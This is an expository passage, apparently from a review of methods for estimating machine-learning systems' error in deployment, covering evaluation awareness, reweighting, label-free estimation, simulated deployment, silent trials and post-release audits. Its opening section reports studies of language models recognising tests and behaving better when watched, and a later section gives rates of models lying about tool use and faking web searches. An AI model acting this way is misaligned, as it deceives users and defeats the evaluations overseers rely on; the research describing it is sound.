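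Counting mentions can miss recognition that a model never puts into words. Heidari and colleagues looked for it inside the models. They compared each model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the difference to score how test-like other prompts appeared. At the best point in each network, the score separated real conversations from test questions with an AUC above 0.7. But it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. An AUC of 0.7 is modest, and the score may partly reflect differences in subject and style between conversations and test questions.

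Souly and colleagues also asked models directly which of two records came from a test. When the tasks were ordinary programming jobs copied from the institute's own use of Claude, the models' accuracy was close to chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were easier to identify as tests. These results are encouraging for tests of everyday work, but less so for tests of rare and dangerous situations. Asking directly may also overstate the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while it works.

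A test can still be valid when the model recognises that the task is unusual. Souly and colleagues point out that if a real request to retrain a model would look as suspicious as the simulated one, the model will suspect a test in both cases. Then r and r′ are equal and the gap disappears. This doesn't apply to suspicion caused by unrealistic surroundings, which would be absent in use.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

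*Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how a model's own values bias its answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. This suggests that the models had not already been treating the prompts as tests, since the note would then have made little difference. However, telling a model that it is being tested may also act as an instruction to be careful, so the note could have a larger effect than a model's own suspicion that it is being tested.

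Changing a model's internal activity avoids that problem. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased. We would expect this if suspicion had been improving its behaviour, although suppressing a feature can have other effects too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that adding or removing test-related reasoning changes how often models take covert actions.

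Bharadwaj discusses work by the company Goodfire and the UK institute, which concluded that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

Knecht and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion after testing eight open-weight models on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted sentences about a possible test into the models' written reasoning, or removed such sentences, and let the models continue. Sentences inserted a third of the way through had almost no effect, but those inserted at the start made the models 11 percentage points more likely to avoid taking a side on political questions. The models may have settled on an answer early and mentioned the test afterwards.

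Those results don't rule out an effect from recognising a test without saying so. When the researchers removed the sentences, the models often wrote similar ones, which suggests that they still suspected a test. The models also gave few harmful answers to begin with, so recognising a test could not have made them look much better.

Other studies have found only a weak link between recognising a test and behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports this for open models, though it examined the change in behaviour in depth for only one of them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work on the *compliance gap*, the difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it believes its answers are observed. The gap exceeded 1 percentage point in only five of 25 models.

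The effect therefore seems to be real in some models and small in many others, and it can go in the opposite direction. A low average across models is weak evidence about any particular one, so developers need to measure e and e′ for the model they plan to release. They can do this only if there are enough tests that the model does not recognise. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they cautioned that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

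## Estimating operational error before release

Developers have to decide whether to release a system before anyone has counted its mistakes in use. By then they have a test error and usually some information about the conditions the system will face. This may include how common each condition will be, unlabelled recordings from the place of use, or records of people talking to an earlier model. Every method of estimating operational error before release combines this kind of information with an assumption about whatever is missing.

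### Testing to an operational profile

The simplest approach is to test the system on the kinds of input it will receive, in the right proportions. Software engineers call this *operational testing*. As *DeepSample* (2024) explains, they select or generate tests according to the expected operational profile, so that the results estimate how reliable a program will be after release. For the road-scene classifier, the steps are:

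1. Divide the conditions of use into groups, such as clear weather and fog.
2. Find each group's share of use, q, from records that don't depend on the model, such as weather data.
3. Draw scenes at random within each group, label them, and measure the error e in each.
4. Add up q × e over the groups.

The test doesn't have to contain the groups in their true proportions, as long as the final estimate weights each group's error rate by its true share of use. The estimate is most precise when the number of test scenes from each group is proportional to q × √(e(1 − e)), where q is the group's share of use and e is a rough guess at its error rate. If fog makes up 25% of use, and the classifier is wrong on about 4% of clear scenes and 24% of foggy ones, about 42% of the test scenes should be foggy.

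Developers can also group inputs by the model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own answer. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) sorts unlabelled operational data into the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the least confident 10%, then draws examples from each group for labelling. If the error rates in the three groups are 1%, 15% and 40%, the overall error rate is 6.3%. Dividing the labels optimally between the groups then takes fewer than half as many labels as a simple random sample of the same precision. Overconfidence makes the grouping less helpful, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because people still label the examples.

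The profile is a forecast, so it can be wrong. If the developers expect fog in 10% of scenes but 25% have fog of the same kind, they will estimate an error of 6% when the operational error is 9%. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) argues that engineers should model the profile explicitly in a reliability assessment. An explicit profile lets a reviewer compare the 10% with weather records. It is harder to notice that a profile is too coarse. If "fog" is a single group and the testers collect only thin fog, the estimate will be too low even if the proportion of fog is correct.

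### Reweighting an existing test

Developers who already have a labelled test set with the wrong mix of conditions can correct the mix by calculation. Under covariate shift, the expected error in use is

R_Q(h) = Σ P(x, y) × w(x) × ℓ(h(x), y), where w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

The weight w(x) is the probability of input x in use divided by its probability in the test. Multiplying P(x, y) by w(x) gives Q(x, y) if P(y | x) and Q(y | x) are equal.

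In the road-scene test, each of the 1,900 clear scenes gets a weight of 75/95, or 0.79, and each of the 100 foggy scenes gets a weight of 25/5, or 5. The classifier's 76 mistakes in clear weather then count as 60, and its 24 mistakes in fog count as 120. That makes 180 mistakes in 2,000 scenes, or 9%. The other four points of the 13% operational error came from dense fog, where P(x) was zero, so reweighting the test scenes could not account for them.

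The confidence interval does not reveal this error, since it runs from about 6.8% to 11.2% and excludes the true figure. It is also more than twice as wide as the interval for the unweighted score, because two-thirds of the weighted mistakes come from only 24 scenes. Heavy weights on a few examples are the usual practical problem with reweighting, and the problem gets worse as developers try to match more input features at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to calculate the weights only for "slices" of the data that matter to the model's loss. It also notes that researchers have mostly studied performance estimation under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. It studies the case where the population and the data quality change together, as when a hospital starts to receive older patients and one of its laboratory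 feeds breaks.

Sometimes the labelled cases are a biased sample. A lender has repayment records only for loans it approved, and a hospital has test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines a correction for these *selective labels* with one for covariate shift. In experiments on eICU, a database of electronic health records, its estimates were closer to the true risk than those from methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. The method assumes that the recorded features explain which cases received labels. If doctors ordered tests for patients who looked ill in ways that nobody wrote down, the estimate will still be biased.

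### Estimating error without labels

Suppose the developers have unlabelled footage from camera cars in a new city. The classifier's confidence still gives them some information about its error. The crudest method takes its average confidence as its accuracy, so an average of 93% implies an error of 7%. This works only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, point out that networks calibrated on their original data are rarely calibrated on new kinds of data.

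They propose a method called *average thresholded confidence*:

1. Score the labelled test examples by the model's confidence.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of test examples below it equals the test error. For the road-scene classifier, 5% of test scenes must fall below it.
3. Find the share of the unlabelled footage that falls below the same threshold. If it is 11%, the estimated error is 11%.

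The number of scenes below the threshold has to match the number that the model gets wrong, but they need not be the same scenes. The method assumes that the two numbers will still match after the shift.

Another method trains two copies of a model with different random seeds and estimates error as the share of new inputs on which they disagree. The estimate is too low when the copies make the same mistakes.

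Garg and colleagues tested these methods on many shifts for which they had labels, so they could compare each estimate with the true accuracy. The table gives the average absolute difference between the two, in percentage points, after calibration on the original data.

| Shift | Reweighting by confidence | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
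| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 10.1 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence did best in every row, but it was still off by 11 points when the test contained new kinds of a familiar class, such as breeds missing from the training data. This is a serious weakness because unfamiliar inputs are a main reason for wanting an estimate. Even the better results may not be good enough for a safety case. The error the sign detector may show in the test is only 2.4 points below the limit, so an average miss of 2.7 points could hide a violation.

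Overall accuracy is also easier to estimate than the figures safety engineers usually need. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines estimates of sensitivity (the share of true cases a model finds) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). On one set of artificial changes to CIFAR-10 images, estimates from thresholded confidence were off by an average of 17.1 points. Setting a separate threshold for each class reduced this to 8.5 points.

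### Why no method works in general

Garg and colleagues also proved a limit on all such methods. Nobody can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on new inputs without an assumption that fixes Q(y | x), the relation between inputs and labels in use, even with complete knowledge of the original distribution and of those inputs.

The pneumonia model shows why. It misses 20% of cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients. Suppose it does so by looking for one kind of shadow on the X-ray. In summer, when 2% of patients have pneumonia, 6.5% of X-rays contain the shadow. In winter, the share rises to 20%. There are at least two explanations:

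- Pneumonia has become more common and looks the same as before (label shift). Then 20% of patients have it, and the model's error is 8%.
- Something harmless has made shadows more common among sick and healthy people alike, so the chance of pneumonia given a shadow is still about 25% (covariate shift). Then about three-quarters of the alarms are false, and the error is about 15.4%.

The X-rays are the same in both cases, so any calculation that uses only the X-rays and the summer data must give the same answer for both and be wrong in at least one. A doctor could find out which case is true by testing a few dozen of the patients with shadows. Similarly, collecting a few hundred labels where the model will be used often improves the error estimate more than a better formula does.

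Thresholded confidence would also miss the effect of a new speed limit on unsigned streets, because the model's confidence, and therefore the estimated error, would stay the same.

### Reading the error off a line

Another approach uses results from other models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on ordinary test data and on shifted data, and found that the two accuracies were often strongly correlated. The relationship held across model designs, training settings and amounts of training data. If several older models have been scored on both kinds of data, a developer can fit a line to their scores and use it to estimate a new model's accuracy on shifted data from its test accuracy.

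This can work well. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, a straight line through the results for AlexNet and ResNet-152 predicts that the model with the lowest error on the old images will have an error of 28.1% on the new ones, and its actual error was 27.8%.

Drawing that line requires labelled data from the new conditions, at least for the older models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids this by measuring how often pairs of networks agree, which requires only unlabelled inputs. When the accuracies of many networks fall on a line, their rates of agreement tend to fall on nearly the same line, so developers can use agreement to estimate the slope and position of the accuracy line.

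The line is an observed pattern that can fail. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images and for the tumour images from different hospitals. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that wrong labels in the training data, together with "nuisance" features that are irrelevant to the label, can be enough to reverse the relationship, so that models with better test accuracy do worse after the shift. Even a line that fits well predicts the same value for all models with the same test score, so it misses differences like the large ones among the 50 copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images.

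### Simulating a deployment with old conversations

The developer of a chatbot often has a better source of information, because the public is already using the previous version. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this source at OpenAI to forecast how often new models would misbehave. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
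2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Use a fixed grader, itself a language model, to count each tracked kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allowed it. They excluded business customers, programming tools and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply to ordinary ChatGPT use. The 20 categories of behaviour ranged from hateful content to lying about the use of tools.

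#### Forecasting the direction of change

The researchers first tested whether the method could predict which behaviours would become more common and which less. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a standard test made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Of the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

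Part of that difference comes from extremism, which accounted for three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions. None of the models failed on any prompt about extremism, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. Including the cases where the rate barely moved, the scores were 20 and 16 out of 27. The simulation still did better, and a test that can't register a change has a real weakness, but 13 cases are too few to show how large the simulation's advantage is.

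#### Forecasting the rate

The simulation also forecast the rates themselves, generally within a factor of two to five. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The data did not support this hypothesis. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable about two times in three).

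| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers explain that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes the old rate a hard prediction to improve on. Among categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of 11. That comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only categories where the old rate is wrong by at least that factor. Developers also don't know before release which rates will change. The first row of the table is a better argument for the method, because lying about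 tools became three times as common and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly.

The simulation's worst failure, in the last row, was on calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It predicted a large fall, but the rate rose by a large amount, so a developer relying on the forecast would have been worse off than one who assumed no change. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

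A second registered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates better than the difficult prompts did. It was better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They also found that they had recorded one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7. This error had favoured their method, and correcting it raised the p-value for the first hypothesis from 0.20 to 0.66.

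#### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on GPT-5.2's:

- The difference between GPT-5.4's replies to the two sets of conversations is the error from traffic.
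- The difference between its simulated replies to its own conversations and its real behaviour is the error from the environment.

The two sources of error can partly cancel out. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, which depends on a working browser. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because improving a simulated browser is easier than predicting what people will ask. But the four models came out within seven months of one another, and a new model with very different abilities might attract very different requests.

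Programming agents are harder to simulate because they change files and send network requests, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm under study. The team therefore had another language model imitate the tools. At first, a judge model comparing real and imitated sessions picked the imitated session as the real one in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model also had the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only network access.

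#### Recognition as a test

The simulation largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests, because its prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete records as tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests and 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates for simulated conversations were much closer to those for real ones, within a factor of 2.6. If the model responds to simulated and real conversations as equally realistic, recognising tests can't change the forecast much.

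#### Independent checks

OpenAI's researchers studied their own company's models using its graders and private data, so outsiders can't repeat the main analysis. The registered predictions and the failed hypothesis make the study more credible than most self-assessments. Outsiders can run a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

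### Stress tests and rare failures

A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million, so developers usually search for rare failures deliberately. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes AdvSim, a system that alters the movements of other vehicles in recorded traffic to make a self-driving system crash. It increased collisions by 376%. Retraining on the altered scenes then brought collisions back down to 17.7% of cases.

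Neither figure is an estimate of how often the car would crash on the road. A stress test draws situations from a distribution Q that the testers have chosen because failures are common in it, while drivers encounter situations with the probabilities P of normal operation. The operational failure rate is

Σ P(s) × fail(s) = Σ Q(s) × [P(s) / Q(s)] × fail(s), summed over situations s,

where fail(s) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if not. Testers can therefore convert a stress-test result by weighting each failure by P(s)/Q(s), a technique called *importance sampling*. Dietterich gives the example of a runway detector. In a search for its weaknesses, 57.2% of the simulated situations fell in regions where it failed, but its estimated probability of failure in normal operation was only 0.58%, about a hundredth as much.

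The conversion requires both probabilities. A team that tries 100 tricks on a chatbot and succeeds with 30 doesn't know how often members of the public will try those tricks, so it can't convert the 30% into a rate of harm. Testers who know the frequencies can use a simpler form, *stratified sampling*. Suppose one road scene in 10,000 has both dense fog and low sun. If the testers collect 500 such scenes and the classifier fails on 150, these failures will occur in 30% × 1/10,000, or 0.003%, of all scenes. If the combination is actually ten times as common, the failures will occur in 0.03% of all scenes.

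Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers who search without regard to frequency may also waste effort on failures that are unrealistic or extremely rare in use, and that fixing these hardly improves the system's reliability. They propose looking for failures that people are fairly likely to encounter.

Harmful outputs from a language model can also be rare because its answers to the same request vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to these answers. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, 1,000 weighted samples per request gave nearly the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. This reduces the computation needed to measure the risk of a given request, but to estimate operational error, developers still need to know how often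 people make that request.

### Extrapolating to more queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events such as record floods, suggests that the worst query's score, −log(−log p), should rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

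For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no harmful answers would therefore still have some warning that they could appear in wider use.

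The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make developers overconfident.

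An estimate within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to investigate, but too coarse to show that a system meets a strict limit. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of about a thousand, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of queries. The method also assumes that test and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model, which would break this assumption. They suggest combining such forecasts with direct searches for failures. Searches can find failures too rare to matter and miss others entirely, but these errors differ from those of forecasts.

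### Silent trials

Developers can get closest to real use by running the finished system on live data while keeping its answers hidden. *AI as an intervention* calls this a *silent trial*, in which a model runs in the background without influencing clinical decisions. Others call it "shadow mode". The steps in a hospital are:

1. Fix the model, its alert threshold and the pass mark.
2. Connect it to the hospital's live records and store its predictions where the staff can't see them.
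3. Wait until the outcomes are known.
4. Compare them with the predictions, overall and for each important group of patients.

A silent trial uses the patients the hospital really treats, so no one has to guess the operational profile. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that shadow-mode data reflect the true mix of cases, the variation in how staff take images, and the workflow. A silent trial also reveals practical faults that a test on stored records would miss. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, these include inputs that arrive late or not at all, and more alerts than staff could handle. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* says the trial should also record how often patients are of a kind the model was not built for. A silent trial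 in Michigan could have exposed the weaknesses of the Epic Sepsis Model before any doctor received an alert.

A silent trial measures the error of the model alone. Nobody sees its answers, so nobody can misunderstand them, rely on them too much or change a treatment because of them. The review of early disease detection therefore warns against treating such a trial as evidence of benefit. To get that evidence, researchers have to show clinicians the output and measure what changes. When self-driving software runs silently while a person drives, it is also tested only in the situations that a human driver gets into, and its own driving might lead to others.

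A trial of a few months can also miss a season, and it is usually too short to catch rare failures. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers use inconsistent terms, report their trials in different ways, and have no formal guidance to follow.

### Whether an open world has an error rate to estimate

All these methods assume that inputs in operation follow a distribution that developers can sample, describe or approximate. Some safety researchers think this is the wrong starting point for systems on public roads. Dietterich observes that if real operation concentrates on a region that the training data cover badly, the guarantees of learning theory no longer apply and the error can be arbitrarily large. He adds that no method is certain to detect every new kind of input. He still recommends estimation by importance sampling,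 but he wants developers to treat safety as continuous control, with people watching for anomalies and near misses and redesigning the system as the world changes.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object to the way safety standards limit their claims to an operational design domain. A human operator keeps an ordinary aircraft or car within its limits. A driverless car has to recognise those limits itself, and respond safely when something suddenly pushes it outside them. They describe incidents that a list of expected conditions might well have left out. A robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of her, and dragged her as it pulled over. Another tracked the front half of an articulated bus and drove into the back half. Groups of robotaxis stopped in the street because a concert elsewhere had overloaded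 the mobile network. Some of these aren't classification errors. A car that stops because it is uncertain may be following its design, but people can die if it blocks a fire engine.

Reliability engineers reply that a probability of failure is well defined once someone has stated the domain and the profile. Zhao and colleagues build a safety argument on this. They start with limited claims from development, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value, and update them with results from operation. Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, considers every set of prior beliefs consistent with those claims and uses the one that gives the worst result, which prevents engineers from introducing optimistic assumptions. But the published versions assume independent demands and a constant profile, and Zhao and colleagues call changes to the profile a major challenge for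 every argument from field testing.

How well the reply works depends on how firmly somebody can enforce the boundary. Let u be the share of demands that fall outside the stated domain. Nobody has tested the system there, so in the worst case it fails every time:

operational error ≤ (1 − u) × error inside the domain + u.

Suppose tests show that the aircraft system misses one sign in 10,000 inside its domain, half of what the objective allows. If one approach in 1,000 falls outside the domain, the system could miss up to 11 signs in 10,000 overall, more than five times the limit. The worst case stays within the limit only if no more than about one approach in 10,000 falls outside the domain.

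An airport operator might achieve that. The signs follow a standard, the airports are on a list, and a pilot can switch the system off in fog. In this setting the engineers' reply is convincing, and an operational error estimated before release can support a safety claim. On city streets, nobody can list all the conditions, and the car itself has to detect when it has left its domain. The developers would then need to show that it rarely fails to do so, and they can't measure that failure rate by testing only on conditions they have thought of. Koopman and Widen are right that a safety claim about such a car has to cover its behaviour outside the domain as well as its error rate inside it.

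## Measuring operational error after release

Once a system is in use, its developers no longer have to guess which inputs it will receive, but they still have to find out which of its answers were wrong. Records from normal use don't show this reliably.

### Why the rate is hard to observe

After release, the right answers for a model's predictions may arrive late or never. The National Academies committee points out that a self-driving car can check its predictions about other vehicles and pedestrians within seconds, by observing where they went. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a developer may never hear that someone followed a chatbot's bad medical advice.

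People often check only some of the cases, and they don't choose them at random. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have cancer, and a model flags 160 of those 200. If doctors test every flagged patient but only 5% of the others, they will find about two of the 40 cancers that the model missed. The hospital's records will then show two misses in 162 known cancers, or 1.2%, although the true miss rate is 20%.

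An intervention can also remove the evidence of a mistake. A safety driver who grabs the wheel prevents the crash that would have shown the software to be wrong. Dietterich describes a case in which a car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of the way, so the car's log shows that it kept its distance. He calls this a *counterfactual near miss*, because the car would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. Detecting such cases requires a causal model of the scene, and he suggests this problem as a thesis topic.

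Incident reports record failures but not how much a system is used, so a rising number of incidents doesn't necessarily mean that the system is getting worse. Accidents involving Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. But Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

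The National Academies committee found little academic literature and few standards or established practices for evaluating machine learning in operation. Developers can borrow most of what they need from survey statistics and reliability engineering.

### Auditing a system in use

A basic audit has five steps:

1. *Fix the measure before release.* Write down what counts as a mistake, the unit (one image or a whole approach to a sign), who decides, and how long to wait for the outcome.
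2. *Audit a random sample.* Give every use a known chance of selection, and label the selected ones whether or not anybody complained.
3. *Add a targeted sample* of uses where mistakes are likely, and correct for the extra attention they receive.
4. *Compare the results with the forecast*, separately for each important subgroup.
5. *Act at thresholds stated in advance.*

The road-scene classifier, whose operational error is 13%, shows why the correction in the third step matters. Suppose 58% of the least confident tenth of its answers are wrong, and 8% of the rest. The team labels 500 scenes from each group and finds 290 mistakes in the low-confidence group and 40 in the other. Pooling the results gives an error of 33%, which is far too high because low-confidence scenes make up half the pooled sample but only a tenth of use. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of use gives 0.1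 × 58% + 0.9 × 8%, or 13%.

This estimate is accurate to about 2.2 points either way, slightly worse than an estimate from the same number of randomly chosen scenes. But the team now has 330 mistakes to study instead of about 130. Auditing only the low-confidence answers would miss more than half of all the mistakes.

Reweighting the old test for the true share of fog gave a forecast of 4% error in clear weather and 24% in fog. The audit found the same 4% in clear weather but 40% in fog, so the errors in fog are the ones to investigate next.

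The threshold for switching off a detector needs some thought because a small audit may not show whether the detector meets its objective. If auditors find one missed sign in 2,000 approaches, the 95% interval for the sign detector's miss rate runs from about 0.1 to 28 in 10,000, which easily includes the objective of 2 in 10,000. The detector would stay on if the rule is to switch it off only once auditors have shown a violation, but it would be switched off if the rule requires them to show compliance. A team that chooses the rule after seeing the result will be tempted to pick the more convenient one.

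Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a team investigates whenever a weekly error rate is above its 95% interval, a system that hasn't changed has a 2.5% chance of triggering an investigation each week, and a 73% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Stricter weekly limits, or statistical tests designed for repeated checks, reduce this risk.

### Combining automated graders with human labels

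Human labels are expensive, so developers of language models often have another model grade the answers. An automated grader can process every reply, but it makes mistakes of its own. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, uses a small set of human labels to correct the grader's total:

estimated error = grader's failure rate on all replies − (grader's failure rate − human failure rate) on a random sample.

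Suppose a grader marks 3.1% of 200,000 replies as failures. People then label 2,000 of these replies, chosen at random, and find 44 failures (2.2%). The grader marked 60 of the same 2,000 (3.0%), so it overcounted by 0.8 points, and the corrected estimate for all the replies is 3.1% − 0.8%, or 2.3%.

The benefit depends on how often the grader and the people disagree about individual replies. Suppose that in this sample the grader flagged 24 replies that people considered fine and missed eight real failures, a disagreement rate of 1.6%. The 95% interval is then about 0.55 points either way, compared with 0.64 for the human labels alone. A later version of the method reduces the grader's influence when it is less accurate. Here it would multiply the grader's contribution by about 0.6 and narrow the interval to 0.46 points either way, which would take about 3,800 human labels to match without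 the grader, instead of 2,000.

The gain shrinks when failures are rare. In the simple version, the grader helps only if it disagrees with people less often than failures occur. If a failure happens once in 10,000 replies, the grader would have to disagree with people on fewer than one reply in 10,000.

The method also needs human labels for a random sample of the same replies, and treats those labels as correct. The grader may start making different mistakes after the model changes, so the team then needs fresh labels. Because Williams and colleagues used a fixed grader, OpenAI's forecasts can be compared with the rates measured in use, but converting either into a true failure rate would require this kind of correction.

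### What a clean record shows

For very rare failures, the audit may find none at all. If the failure rate is p and uses are independent, the probability of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the record still allows, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 uses without a failure. For the sign detector's objective of 2 in 10,000, it takes about 15,000 approaches. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 47,000 uses. With two failures, it takes 63,000.

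A system can meet its requirement and still fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 uses without a failure. For an 80% chance, the rate would have to be about 1 in 134,000.

The uses counted in n must also be checked for failures. If the checkers notice only half the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. Independence matters just as much, because 15,000 approaches to the same few signs provide little evidence about other signs. Broadwater mentions server conditions as one reason a language model's repeated answers may be correlated.

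### Mileage and the safety of driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

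Commercial fleets have since driven farther than any test fleet could. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

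| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |

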